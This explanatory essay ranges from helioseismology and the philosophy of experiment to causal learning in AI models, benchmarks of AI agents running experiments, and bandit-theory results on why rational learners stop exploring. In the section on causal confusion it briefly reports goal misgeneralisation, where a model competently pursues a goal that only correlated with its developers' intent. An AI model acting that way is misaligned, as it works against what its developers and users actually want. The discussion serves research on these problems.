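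Sound waves have also helped to settle the other factor, the amount of heavy elements. The waves' speed depends slightly on how the gas responds to compression, which reveals this amount without relying on opacity or on the lines in sunlight. According to Amarsi and Grevesse, this method gives between 17.5 and 19.9 grams per kilogram of hydrogen, a range that includes their own figure of 19.1 but not the higher values of the 1990s. Their figure is therefore probably about right, which makes the opacities more suspect. According to *Structure and Dynamics of the Sun's Interior* (2025), a review of what sound waves reveal, higher opacities could remove the mismatch. Buldgen and colleagues (2025) estimated opacity from the waves themselves in *Helioseismic inference of the solar radiative opacity*.

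Higher opacity for iron is unlikely to be the whole answer. The sun's surface has about 200 times less lithium than the cloud it formed from, so some process must carry lithium down to layers hot enough to destroy it. Standard models leave this process out. When modellers add it, the model predicts 43% fewer neutrinos than detectors have measured from the fusion reactions catalysed by carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Amarsi and Grevesse conclude that a full solution "still eludes us".

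### Whether experiments are better than observations

Many philosophers hold that experiment is a better source of knowledge than observation, even in principle. Ian Hacking took the most extreme position, writing that "astronomy is not a natural science at all" because astronomers cannot create the phenomena they study. In *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, Boyd and Matthiessen set out and reject the arguments that experiment is superior.

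Adrian Currie and Arnon Levy argue for experiments because they give researchers control. An experimenter can isolate an object, change one property at a time and repeat the test as often as necessary, which produces plentiful, detailed and relevant data. Boyd and Matthiessen agree that such data are valuable but argue that researchers can also get them without manipulation. Some natural events, such as mass extinctions, are rare, but cosmic rays hit the earth more often than any laboratory could produce them. Mikhalevich adds that researchers can gain control by choosing where and when to look. The physicists at Sudbury did this by putting their detector under two kilometres of rock to keep out cosmic rays.

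Samir Okasha uses probability to argue that an experiment can support a claim such as "all ravens are black" better than a chance observation can. Someone who comes across a black raven learns at the same moment that it is a raven and that it is black, which need not support the claim. An experimenter first obtains a raven and then checks its colour. The check could have disproved the claim, so finding that the raven is black makes the claim more probable. Boyd and Matthiessen reply that a birdwatcher who goes to a place known for ravens and then looks at their colour exposes the claim to the same risk. Okasha would call that a rudimentary experiment, but then most of astronomy is experimental too, and the advantage doesn't come from manipulating anything.

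Randomised trials are a stronger case for experiment, because they deal with confounders that nobody has thought of. Boyd and Matthiessen accept this but say that it matters most where researchers know least about the possible confounders. They also note that an intervention can destroy information. If a man tossed a coin to choose his clothes, someone with records from only those days would never discover that the weather normally affects what he wears.

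They propose judging a method by how many of the competing hypotheses it can reliably tell apart. This depends on factors such as how clear the signal is, how well researchers understand the background noise, and how widely the conditions vary. The neutrino detectors fit this proposal well. Nobody manipulated the sun at Homestake or Sudbury, but Sudbury succeeded because it used a second reaction, for which the two explanations predicted different counts. Kelvin had no such measurement of the sun, and all his data fitted both a sun heated by gravity alone and one with an additional source of heat.

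But scientists observing the sun have relied heavily on experiments done elsewhere. The Sudbury physicists could interpret their counts only because earlier laboratory work had established how neutrinos and atomic nuclei behave. Likewise, observations of sound waves could not settle which of two explanations of the opacity problem was right, and some of the evidence for one of them came from an experiment in which iron was heated.

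Boyd and Matthiessen argue that even if experiments on the sun would be better, this has no bearing on which method to choose, because no scientist could ever do them. They are right about the choice of method, but the lack of such experiments should still affect how confident scientists are in the result. A physicist who could change the iron content of a star and watch the sound waves respond would not need to assume that a speck of iron at less than half the density behaves like the iron in the sun. Since nobody can do that, the assumption remains, and an estimate of the sun's opacity should have a wider margin of error than the measurement of the foil.

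## What AI models learn about actions from recorded data

Like astronomers, AI models learn mostly from records of things they did not manipulate. A language model, for example, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then use it to write programs, give advice and run experiments, all of which require it to predict the effects of actions. AI researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about these effects from records alone.

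### The argument from causal confusion

A model is causally confused if it mistakes a correlation for a causal effect, such as by concluding that wearing shorts increases ice cream sales. In 2022, when large models learned mostly from fixed datasets, some AI safety researchers argued that bigger models and datasets would not fix this confusion.

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its average error on the records, a method known as empirical risk minimisation. Any correlation that reduces this error is useful, whether or not it would still hold after an intervention. If clothes help to predict purchases and the records leave out the weather, the network will learn to use the clothes.

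More varied records don't solve the problem if they leave out the cause. Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of days in the man's old town and his less sunny new one, and the records mention neither the weather nor the town. On days when he wears shorts, he buys ice cream 83% of the time in one town and 56% in the other. The network will predict about 75%, which is wrong for both, and more records from the two towns will only make that figure more precise. If the records included the town, the network could learn both rates, but the data still wouldn't show that the shorts have no effect.

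The 2022 argument for this point used a faulty formula for P(Y | X = 1). The formula averaged over P(Z), the share of all days that are sunny, which gives P(Y | do(X = 1)). It should have averaged over P(Z | X = 1), the share of days *with shorts* that are sunny. The conclusion still holds with the correct formula because this share also depends on the climate, falling from 89% to 47% when he moves.

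A confused model can still predict well as long as conditions stay the same, but using it as an agent changes the conditions. For example, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank might charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Language models can have a similar problem with their own writing, because training teaches them to treat earlier text as evidence about the person who wrote it. If a model writes a wrong step in a calculation and continues from it, it may assume an expert wrote the step and take that as evidence that the step was right.

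The researchers expected two kinds of failure from a confused model. It might be incompetent in new conditions, or it might competently pursue something that had only correlated with what its developers wanted, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. They did not claim that either was certain, and thought the most important open question was whether further training could remove the confusion.

### Replies to the argument, and what has changed

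Text contains a lot of explicit causal knowledge. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it by reading, and a language model can be trained on the same books. This helps with causes that somebody has already discovered and described, but less with a new drug or an unfamiliar machine, about which nobody has written anything reliable.

Another reply was that a network can infer a hidden cause. If the records also mention sunscreen and crowded beaches, the network could work out that something makes them all more common at the same time. Defenders of the argument answered that the network couldn't identify the right hidden cause without labels or interventions. The biologist Gregor Mendel inferred hidden factors in inheritance, but he did it by choosing which pea plants to cross.

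A more general version of this reply is that a network forced to compress ever more data should eventually learn a single hidden cause, because that is a shorter explanation than a long list of separate correlations. This may often happen, but it can't when the rival theories are equally short, as they were for the two lamps that always matched.

Critics also said that a model could learn from its own mistakes once it began to act. This would work well in the shorts example, where fifty days of handing out shorts would produce about 29 purchases instead of the 41 predicted from the recorded rate. Defenders worried that further training on new *records* would only replace the old correlations with new ones, which would fail at the next change.

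Large models no longer learn only from fixed records. Developers now routinely train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A model that learns to program this way can run its code and try a different change when a test fails.

Reinforcement learning corrects a model only about the kinds of action it tries. Developers prefer environments where results arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, such as software and simulations. A model may therefore learn from a million changes to computer programs without ever changing a country's interest rate. More practice with programs would not show whether what it learned from them generalises to interest rates.

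### Learning how to experiment from records

A model might learn from records how to investigate a system, even if the records don't show how that particular system works. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this idea with simulated systems of five variables, A to E. Which variables affected which, and how strongly, changed in every episode. An agent had five turns to set variables and watch the results, and then had to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

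The agent never acted during training and learned only to imitate the recorded actions of an expert program, which set each variable in turn, worked out the causes, and then chose the best action. The records excluded every system in which variable D affected variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent in systems where D was the main influence on E.

The agent still achieved nearly the highest possible reward. It had learned to test every variable and use whatever it found, including an effect that had never occurred in its training data. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far. But the agent had to intervene on the new system, because observing it was not enough in a follow-up test.

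In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant. The agent learned to test only those five, even when it had never seen that set marked.

Written explanations helped agents with harder problems. In one game, the objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was odd in the feature that mattered. In one set of records, the rewarded object was always odd in all three features, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. The researchers also trained agents to predict a written explanation of each result. Agents that had learned explanations about shape later picked the object with the odd shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture picked the one with the odd texture. The explanations determined which feature the agents used, and incorrect explanations would have done so just as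 effectively.

Lampinen and colleagues then tried a similar game on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They showed it four worked examples in which two of the three features mattered, then a new case in which the third mattered. Chinchilla could solve the new case only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results partly answer Pearl's criticism that a machine learning system which only fits observed data can never get beyond correlations. He is right about records that contain no interventions. But text contains many reports of what people did and what happened next, and an experiment's results are still interventional data when a system only reads about them.

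The experiments used small systems without feedback, and the recorded expert knew exactly how to investigate them. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models which also practise acting will usually learn more dependable strategies. The main lesson for the scaling debate is that a model can lack information about a system at first and still learn how it works, if it can experiment before its decisions matter.

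### When robust decisions require a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

They measure performance by regret, the difference between the average result of an agent's decisions and the best average result possible. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. It must cope with every *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a fixed value, adding two to it, or reversing it. It must also cope with every mixture, in which chance decides which of several local interventions takes place. Some of these interventions are on variables that the agent can't see.

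An example shows why an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with all of this. In it, an agent bets a dollar each day, at even odds, on whether a machine will stop. The machine overheats on half of all days. It stops on 80% of the days when it overheats and 30% of other days, or 55% overall. A warning light comes on during 95% of the days when the machine overheats and 5% of other days, but does not affect the machine. Before betting, the agent learns only what somebody has done to the system.

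Suppose somebody makes the machine overheat with probability q and otherwise forces it to keep running. The chance of a stop is 0.8 × q, so a perfect agent will bet on a stop only if q is above 62.5%. Someone who sees only the agent's bets can find this switching point and calculate that an overheated machine stops 0.5 / 0.625 = 80% of the time. If somebody instead heats the machine with probability q and otherwise cools it, the agent switches at 40%, and the observer can calculate that a cooled machine stops (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 30% of the time.

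Suppose somebody forces the warning light on with probability q, and otherwise forces the machine to keep running. The light doesn't affect whether the machine stops, so the chance of a stop is 0.55 × q, and a perfect agent starts betting on a stop once q passes 91%. A confused agent expects a stop on 77.5% of days with the light on, because that is the rate in the records, so it starts betting on a stop once q passes about 65%. If q is 75%, the confused agent bets on a stop when the chance is only 41%. It loses 17.5 cents a day on average, while the opposite bet would gain 17.5 cents.

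Richens and Everitt use switching points of this kind to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the outcome. The reconstruction is exact for a perfect agent in almost all environments. If the agent has a small regret, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to that regret, and the reconstruction may miss very weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

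According to the theorem, one could recover the causal model from the agent's choices. This does not establish that the agent contains a diagram of causes. The theorem does not apply to an agent that does well in only a few conditions, though Richens and Everitt expect that one could recover part of the model from such an agent's choices. It also covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as bets and diagnoses. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose actions do change the environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

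Both sides of the scaling debate can use this result. If a model handles every change on the list, it isn't causally confused, however it was trained. But the theorem also means that the training data and the learner's assumptions would have to rule out any rival causal model that calls for different decisions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To judge those patients' risks without relearning them from scratch, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge, and the records it learns from may not supply it.

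### A network that predicted orbits

Accurate predictions alone are much weaker evidence of a correct theory. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun, and his theory also applied to problems that Kepler's did not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's theory.

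Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers, and the training data came to 20 billion tokens, the units that such a network reads.

The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets in new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, their average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of simply assuming the planet would not move.

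The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. If it had learned to predict orbits by using Newton's theory, a few examples should have been enough. They first gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems, with 1,000 held back for the final predictions. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does, so no network could calculate the force from positions alone. The researchers therefore supplied two of the true forces from each held-back system, and the network only had to predict how the force would change with distance.

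To see what rule the predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to five random samples of the predictions. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
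| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

All five formulas are wrong, no two agree, and three do not involve distance at all. The software returns its best formula even when nothing simple fits, so these results don't mean that the network had adopted five different theories. They do show that it was not applying one law everywhere. Symbolic regression could have found such a law, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers replaced the network with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

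They also checked whether the problem was that the planets were much lighter than their suns, by training a new network on 10 million systems of two bodies with similar masses. The forces it predicted fitted m₁ / exp(r), which is also wrong.

The same study suggests that a network instead learns what it needs to make its predictions and can lose other information. The researchers trained networks on moves from the board game Othello, and nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal. When the researchers asked one network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but its board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Similarly, a network can predict an undisturbed orbit without calculating a force.

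Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models now exist, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

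### From Kepler to Newton

In reply, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had failed because of its inductive biases and that three simple changes would fix it.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the network reads positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the codes of neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the positions back from the trained codes, they recovered 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. A force that depends on distance is hard to learn from such imprecise positions.

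In smaller experiments they measured how the map improves with data. The error was roughly proportional to

V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Ten times as many bins therefore need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. The simplest remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That lets small errors build up when the network predicts many steps ahead, so the simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly off. Their second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. For every amount of data they tried, the network trained with the right amount of noise predicted better than the version with bins.

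The network now predicted well and had a good map, but it still hadn't found Newton's theory. It had found Kepler's. The change that mattered was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. The network therefore needs only two positions to predict the next one, if it can calculate the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead.

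Liu and colleagues tested which of these each network had learned by trying to read the force, and the size and shape of the ellipse, from its internal activity. A score of 1 means a perfect reading:

| Positions the network could see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by their accuracy on recorded orbits would have picked the one that had learned Kepler's ellipses. The difference should matter after an intervention. If a rocket pushed a planet onto a new orbit, the ellipse would at first be based mostly on positions from the old orbit, while the force law would need only the two latest positions. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of advantage in unfamiliar conditions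 but did not test it.

The reply is convincing evidence that transformers do not have to fail as they did in the earlier result, but weaker evidence that they can discover laws unaided. Every orbit in the new data had the same central mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position. Vafa and colleagues had used suns of many different masses, and two positions are not enough to work out an unknown sun's pull. The reply's researchers also had to know about forces to look for them inside the network, and the network did not produce an equation itself.

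According to the published summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, such biases need not contain much knowledge of the law. That seems fair for the first two changes, but the researchers chose a limit of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws. Nobody would know which limit to choose for an undiscovered law.

### AI agents that choose their own experiments

The orbit networks could not push a planet to see what happened. Several groups have now measured how well AI agents do when they can run experiments, and two of the resulting benchmarks score prediction separately from understanding. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents must find a hidden force law and are graded on both their forecasts and their explanations. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a correct answer rests on the correct mechanism. In its tests, agents recovered mechanisms better when they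 combined observation with intervention, and stopping too early was a major weakness.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget for buying observations and randomised experiments to find which variables directly affected an outcome. The variables had meaningless names, so agents could not rely on what they had read. Across 6,727 attempts by 13 models, most of the errors the researchers could trace came from designing experiments rather than interpreting results. Design accounted for 94.4% of these errors in systems where effects were proportional to their causes, and 84.5% in the others.

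The typical mistake was to change one variable without holding the others fixed, which can make an indirect cause look like a direct one. When given experiments that held the other variables fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the direct causes correctly in 14 of 15 systems, compared with nine when the experiments left those variables free.

When the agent had 125 times as much money to spend, its success rate in the proportional systems rose from 17% to 78%, mainly because it tested more variables. But it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. When given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run controlled experiments began to do so, and reached success rates of 87%, 73% and 40%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to, and found all the direct causes in every system in the same set.

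These systems had no hidden causes. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task that included them. An agent learns that the output of a system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, has dropped. It has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a repair. The researchers assigned each control's role at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses helped little. A repair counted as working if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

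GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53% of cases, and in 43% it also explained the causes well enough to pass. The figures for passing both tests were 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Success depended heavily on the kind of problem:

| What the repair required | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the one control that reaches a hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
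| Finding a dose that is neither too low nor too high | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Combining two controls that work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Fixing two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Treating two subgroups differently, plus a second fix | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Each OpenAI figure comes from three runs on six systems, so small differences between them mean little. All the models score low in the last two rows, which cover problems where changing one control at a time never produces a full repair.

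The OpenAI models usually tested a control that mattered and moved it in the helpful direction, but only about half of their investigations tried a complete repair. Across all agents, those that tried a complete repair recommended it 95% of the time. The difficulty was choosing what to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, correctly answered 96% of questions that specified which comparison to make, but it repaired almost none of the failing systems.

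Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, found that a simple program did nearly as well as the best agent. The program tested the controls in order of how strongly they correlated with the output, and it found a working repair in 51% of cases. A standard algorithm also recovered causal graphs better than the language models in the study. Those models were older, though, and Deb and colleagues present their results as a check on the benchmark, not as an assessment of AI.

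Poor record-keeping explains some of the failures in *ACED*. Each agent could see only its latest result and its own notes, though it could also run code on the earlier data. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the whole history of its investigation, it passed both tests in 56% of cases, up from 41% in its first run.

### Finding laws without being told to look

All of these agents knew there was something to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) invited 12 language models to explore simulated rooms containing balls and boxes, without telling them that anything was unusual. The models could move objects and build measuring devices. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics was different. In one room, for example, two balls rose into the air whenever they came close together.

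GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law correctly and support it with experiments. Claude Opus 5 also stated the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports met the evidence requirement. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, judged the reports.

One of the successful investigations shows how an agent can choose between theories that fit the same data. A red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, then changed back when they collided again. The balls may have exchanged colours, or each may have flipped between red and blue whenever it was hit. More collisions between red and blue balls would have fitted both theories. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

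Models often failed because they ignored a surprise. In another room, a still ball began to move while the model was holding a different one. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test to find out why, and discovered the law. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and continued with its plan.

Models also reported physical laws that did not exist. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of the reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. One model concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball travelled further across it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

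Telling GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be different and giving it a clue about each room raised its discovery rate to 28.6%. Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 did not help. The model still stopped after about 40 turns, sometimes with questions it had generated left unanswered.

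## Why a rational learner can settle on the wrong theory

GPT-6 Astra was probably wrong to stop exploring its simulated rooms so early, but stopping early can be the right decision. Even an affordable, harmless test takes time or money, or means missing another opportunity. Suppose a test costs $1 and has a 1% chance of revealing an improvement worth $50. The test is worth 50 cents on average, so a sensible learner skips it. A learner that skips all such tests will miss some improvements, and it may act on a false theory forever without making any error in reasoning.

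### An old machine and a new one

Economists and statisticians study this problem with "multi-armed bandits", named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. In their survey *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki describe the choice as one between exploration, trying the options to find the best, and exploitation, using the option the learner believes is best.

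Suppose a learner can play two machines. The old one pays 50 cents on every play. The new one pays $1 on either 70% or 30% of plays, on average, and nothing on the rest. The learner initially considers the two rates equally likely.

By Bayes' rule, each win on the new machine multiplies the odds that it is the good kind by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each loss multiplies them by 3/7. A win and a loss cancel out, so only the difference between the number of wins and losses matters. If the first play loses, the odds are 3 to 7, or a 30% probability that the machine is good. Another play would then pay an average of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42 cents. That is less than the old machine pays, but another play might still be worthwhile, because a learner that finds out the new machine is good will gain an average of 20 cents on every later play.

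The value of the discovery depends on how much the learner cares about later plays. Suppose a dollar won on the next play is worth β dollars now, a dollar won on the play after that is worth β² dollars, and so on. The best policy is to give up on the new machine once its losses exceed its wins by some number k.

To find k, suppose the learner considers playing until losses have gained one more on wins. Let x be the average value, seen from now, of a dollar paid at that moment if the machine is good, and let y be the same for a bad machine. They satisfy

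x = β × (0.3 + 0.7x²) and y = β × (0.7 + 0.3y²).

If p is the probability that the machine is good, playing on is worthwhile when

p × (1 − x) > (1 − p) × (1 − y).

The left side is proportional to the expected gain from a good machine, and the right side to the expected loss from a bad one. With β = 0.8, x is 2/7 and y is 2/3. After one loss, p is 0.3, so the left side is 0.214 and the right side is 0.233. This learner should give up after a single loss. More patient learners should persist for longer:

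| Value now of $1 on the next play | Give up when losses lead by | Chance of giving up on a good machine |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 1 | 43% |
| 90 cents | 2 | 18% |
| 95 cents | 3 | 8% |
| 99 cents | 4 | 3% |
| 99.9 cents | 7 | 0.3% |

The last column is (3/7)ᵏ. Let r be the chance that losses ever outnumber wins on a good machine. This happens at once if the first play loses, which has probability 0.3. If the first play wins, losses have to draw level and then gain one more, and each of these steps has probability r. So r = 0.3 + 0.7r², which gives r = 3/7 or r = 1. Wins tend to increasingly outnumber losses on a good machine, so losses may never take the lead, and r must be 3/7. To lead by k, losses have to gain one on wins k times, each with probability r.

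The learner can know all this in advance. When the least patient learner in the table gives up, it thinks there is a 30% chance that the machine is good, and 30% of the learners who give up in this position are in fact abandoning a good machine. Giving up is still its best policy because it values later plays so little.

### Why later results do not correct the error

After giving up on the new machine, the learner gets 50 cents from the old one every time, whether the new machine is good or bad. These results can't change the odds, so its estimate stays at 30% even after a million more plays. A hundred plays on the new machine would almost certainly show whether it is good, but the learner doesn't try them because of its current estimate.

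*Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) proves a general version of this for a choice between a safe option and a risky one. Under the paper's conditions, the learner approaches the truth if and only if it spends an unlimited amount of time on the risky option.

Some assumptions make exploration unnecessary. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) studies a greedy learner, which always picks whatever looks best so far. This learner can get stuck if there is a "decoy", a false theory that correctly predicts the results of an inferior option and implies that this option is the best. In the example, "the new machine wins 30% of the time" is a decoy when the truth is 70%, because it correctly predicts 50 cents from the old machine and makes the old machine look better. If the learner knew that the two machines' average payouts always add up to $1.20, it could work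 out from the old machine's 50 cents that the new one pays 70 cents, so there would be no decoy.

The paper proves that a greedy learner's average loss per play shrinks to zero, whatever its early results, if and only if the true theory has no decoy. If it has one, the learner may fail for ever, though the chance of that can be quite low.

### Prices that teach a seller nothing

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild applied this reasoning to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Each price is like a slot machine, because the seller has to charge it to find out how customers respond. Rothschild assumed a finite list of prices, demand that stays the same, and a seller who plans over an unlimited future but values later profits less. Under these assumptions, even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn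 which price is best.

A longer list of prices doesn't remove the problem. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which the seller can charge anything from $0.50 to $1.50. At a price of p dollars, the chance that a customer buys is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 78 cents in the first case and $1.33 in the second. At $1, half of all customers buy in both cases, so sales at that price don't reveal which is true.

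Suppose the seller thinks the second case is twice as likely as the first. The average chance of a sale is then 1 − 0.5p, and the price that earns most from the next customer is exactly $1. If the seller considers only the next customer, it will charge $1 for ever and learn nothing. It will earn an average of 50 cents per customer, when the best price would earn about 54 cents in the first case or 53 in the second. Harrison and colleagues show that sellers who start with other beliefs can also get stuck, because their prices may converge on the uninformative one.

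Harrison and colleagues also show that the seller can avoid getting stuck at little cost. If it always sets a price far enough from the uninformative one, its beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast. In this example, charging 90 cents instead of $1 would cost the stuck seller about 1% of its expected revenue. At that price, 59% of customers would buy in the first case and 53% in the second, so the seller could gradually learn from its sales which case was true. Under two modified versions of the short-sighted policy, the seller's total loss, compared with a seller who knew demand from the start, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

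Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved a more general result. Their learner can choose among many kinds of action, not just prices. It updates its beliefs correctly, discounts the future, and may give up some reward now to get information. Under general conditions its beliefs eventually settle down, but not always on the truth, because the best policy leads to complete learning only in some problems.

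A learner that doesn't use Bayes' rule can also get stuck. *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* examines a learner that treats its current best estimate as certain. With positive probability, its estimates converge on a wrong value at which its actions produce no useful information.

The results about *optimal* learners depend on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists among the field's myths the belief that the best-known optimal rule for bandits always leads to incomplete learning. The belief is true for learners that discount the future, but Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule learns completely. The table of machines shows the same tendency, since k grows without limit as β approaches 1. Real learners do discount, however, if only because they may break down, lose their funding or die.

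The results also assume that customers don't think about what the seller is learning. A buyer who expects to return may refuse a fair price today so that the seller will charge less tomorrow. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, a seller facing such buyers often does best by setting prices that reveal nothing useful.

### Beliefs that nobody puts to the test

When several people learn about one another, their false beliefs can support each other. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a situation in which everyone does what is best given their beliefs and is right about what actually happens, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Since nobody does act differently, nobody sees evidence against the false beliefs.

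A self-confirming equilibrium is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, which requires each person to be right about what would happen if they changed their own action. Fudenberg and Levine also claimed that, under some further conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample, so those conditions are not enough to rule out the effects of false beliefs.

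*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), also by Fudenberg and Levine, shows that patient people will correct some false beliefs by experimenting, but not others. Its main example is a law in the Babylonian code of Hammurabi that required a man accused of a crime to jump into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused got the accuser's house. The law seems to depend on the belief that guilty people are more likely to drown than innocent ones.

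Teaching children that lightning strikes criminals would have been simpler, but the belief would not last. Patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, discover that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and carry on committing crimes.

The belief about the river is harder to test. Young people who commit crimes are accused and sometimes drown, so they learn that crime isn't worthwhile. The false belief is about what would happen to someone who accused an innocent man. An accuser can test this only after a crime, and crimes are rare. Even if he learned that the river drowns innocent people as often as guilty ones, he might wait years for a chance to use that knowledge. So he doesn't test the belief, and he continues to hold it.

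The paper argues that false beliefs last longest when they concern events at least two steps away from what people normally do. A game with three players shows how such a belief can leave everyone worse off. Each player in turn can take $1 and end the game, or pass, and if all three pass they get $2 each. Suppose the third player would pass, but the second believes he would take the dollar. The second player would therefore take it herself, and the first player, who knows this, takes it before she can. Because the second player never gets a turn, she never discovers that the third would have passed.

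The proofs assume that people update their beliefs rationally, live for a very long time and care a great deal about the future. They also apply only to games in which nobody moves more than once in a single round. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that people also experiment for other reasons or by accident, but they expect two-step beliefs to persist anyway.

Some false beliefs lead people to take actions that expose the error. The economist who recommended 4% inflation would see unemployment return to 5% soon after the government took the advice. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine trace both this mistake and the self-confirming kind to a false belief about something that nobody has tried. An economist who wrongly believed that 4% inflation would cause a depression would advise against it, so he would see nothing to change his mind.

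### Exploring for ever

The obvious remedy is to keep testing. Suppose the learner with two machines plays whichever looks better, but plays the other on a random 1% of turns. If it continues forever, it will play both machines infinitely often, so its estimates will converge on the true rates. This is guaranteed regardless of the learner's patience, luck or initial beliefs.

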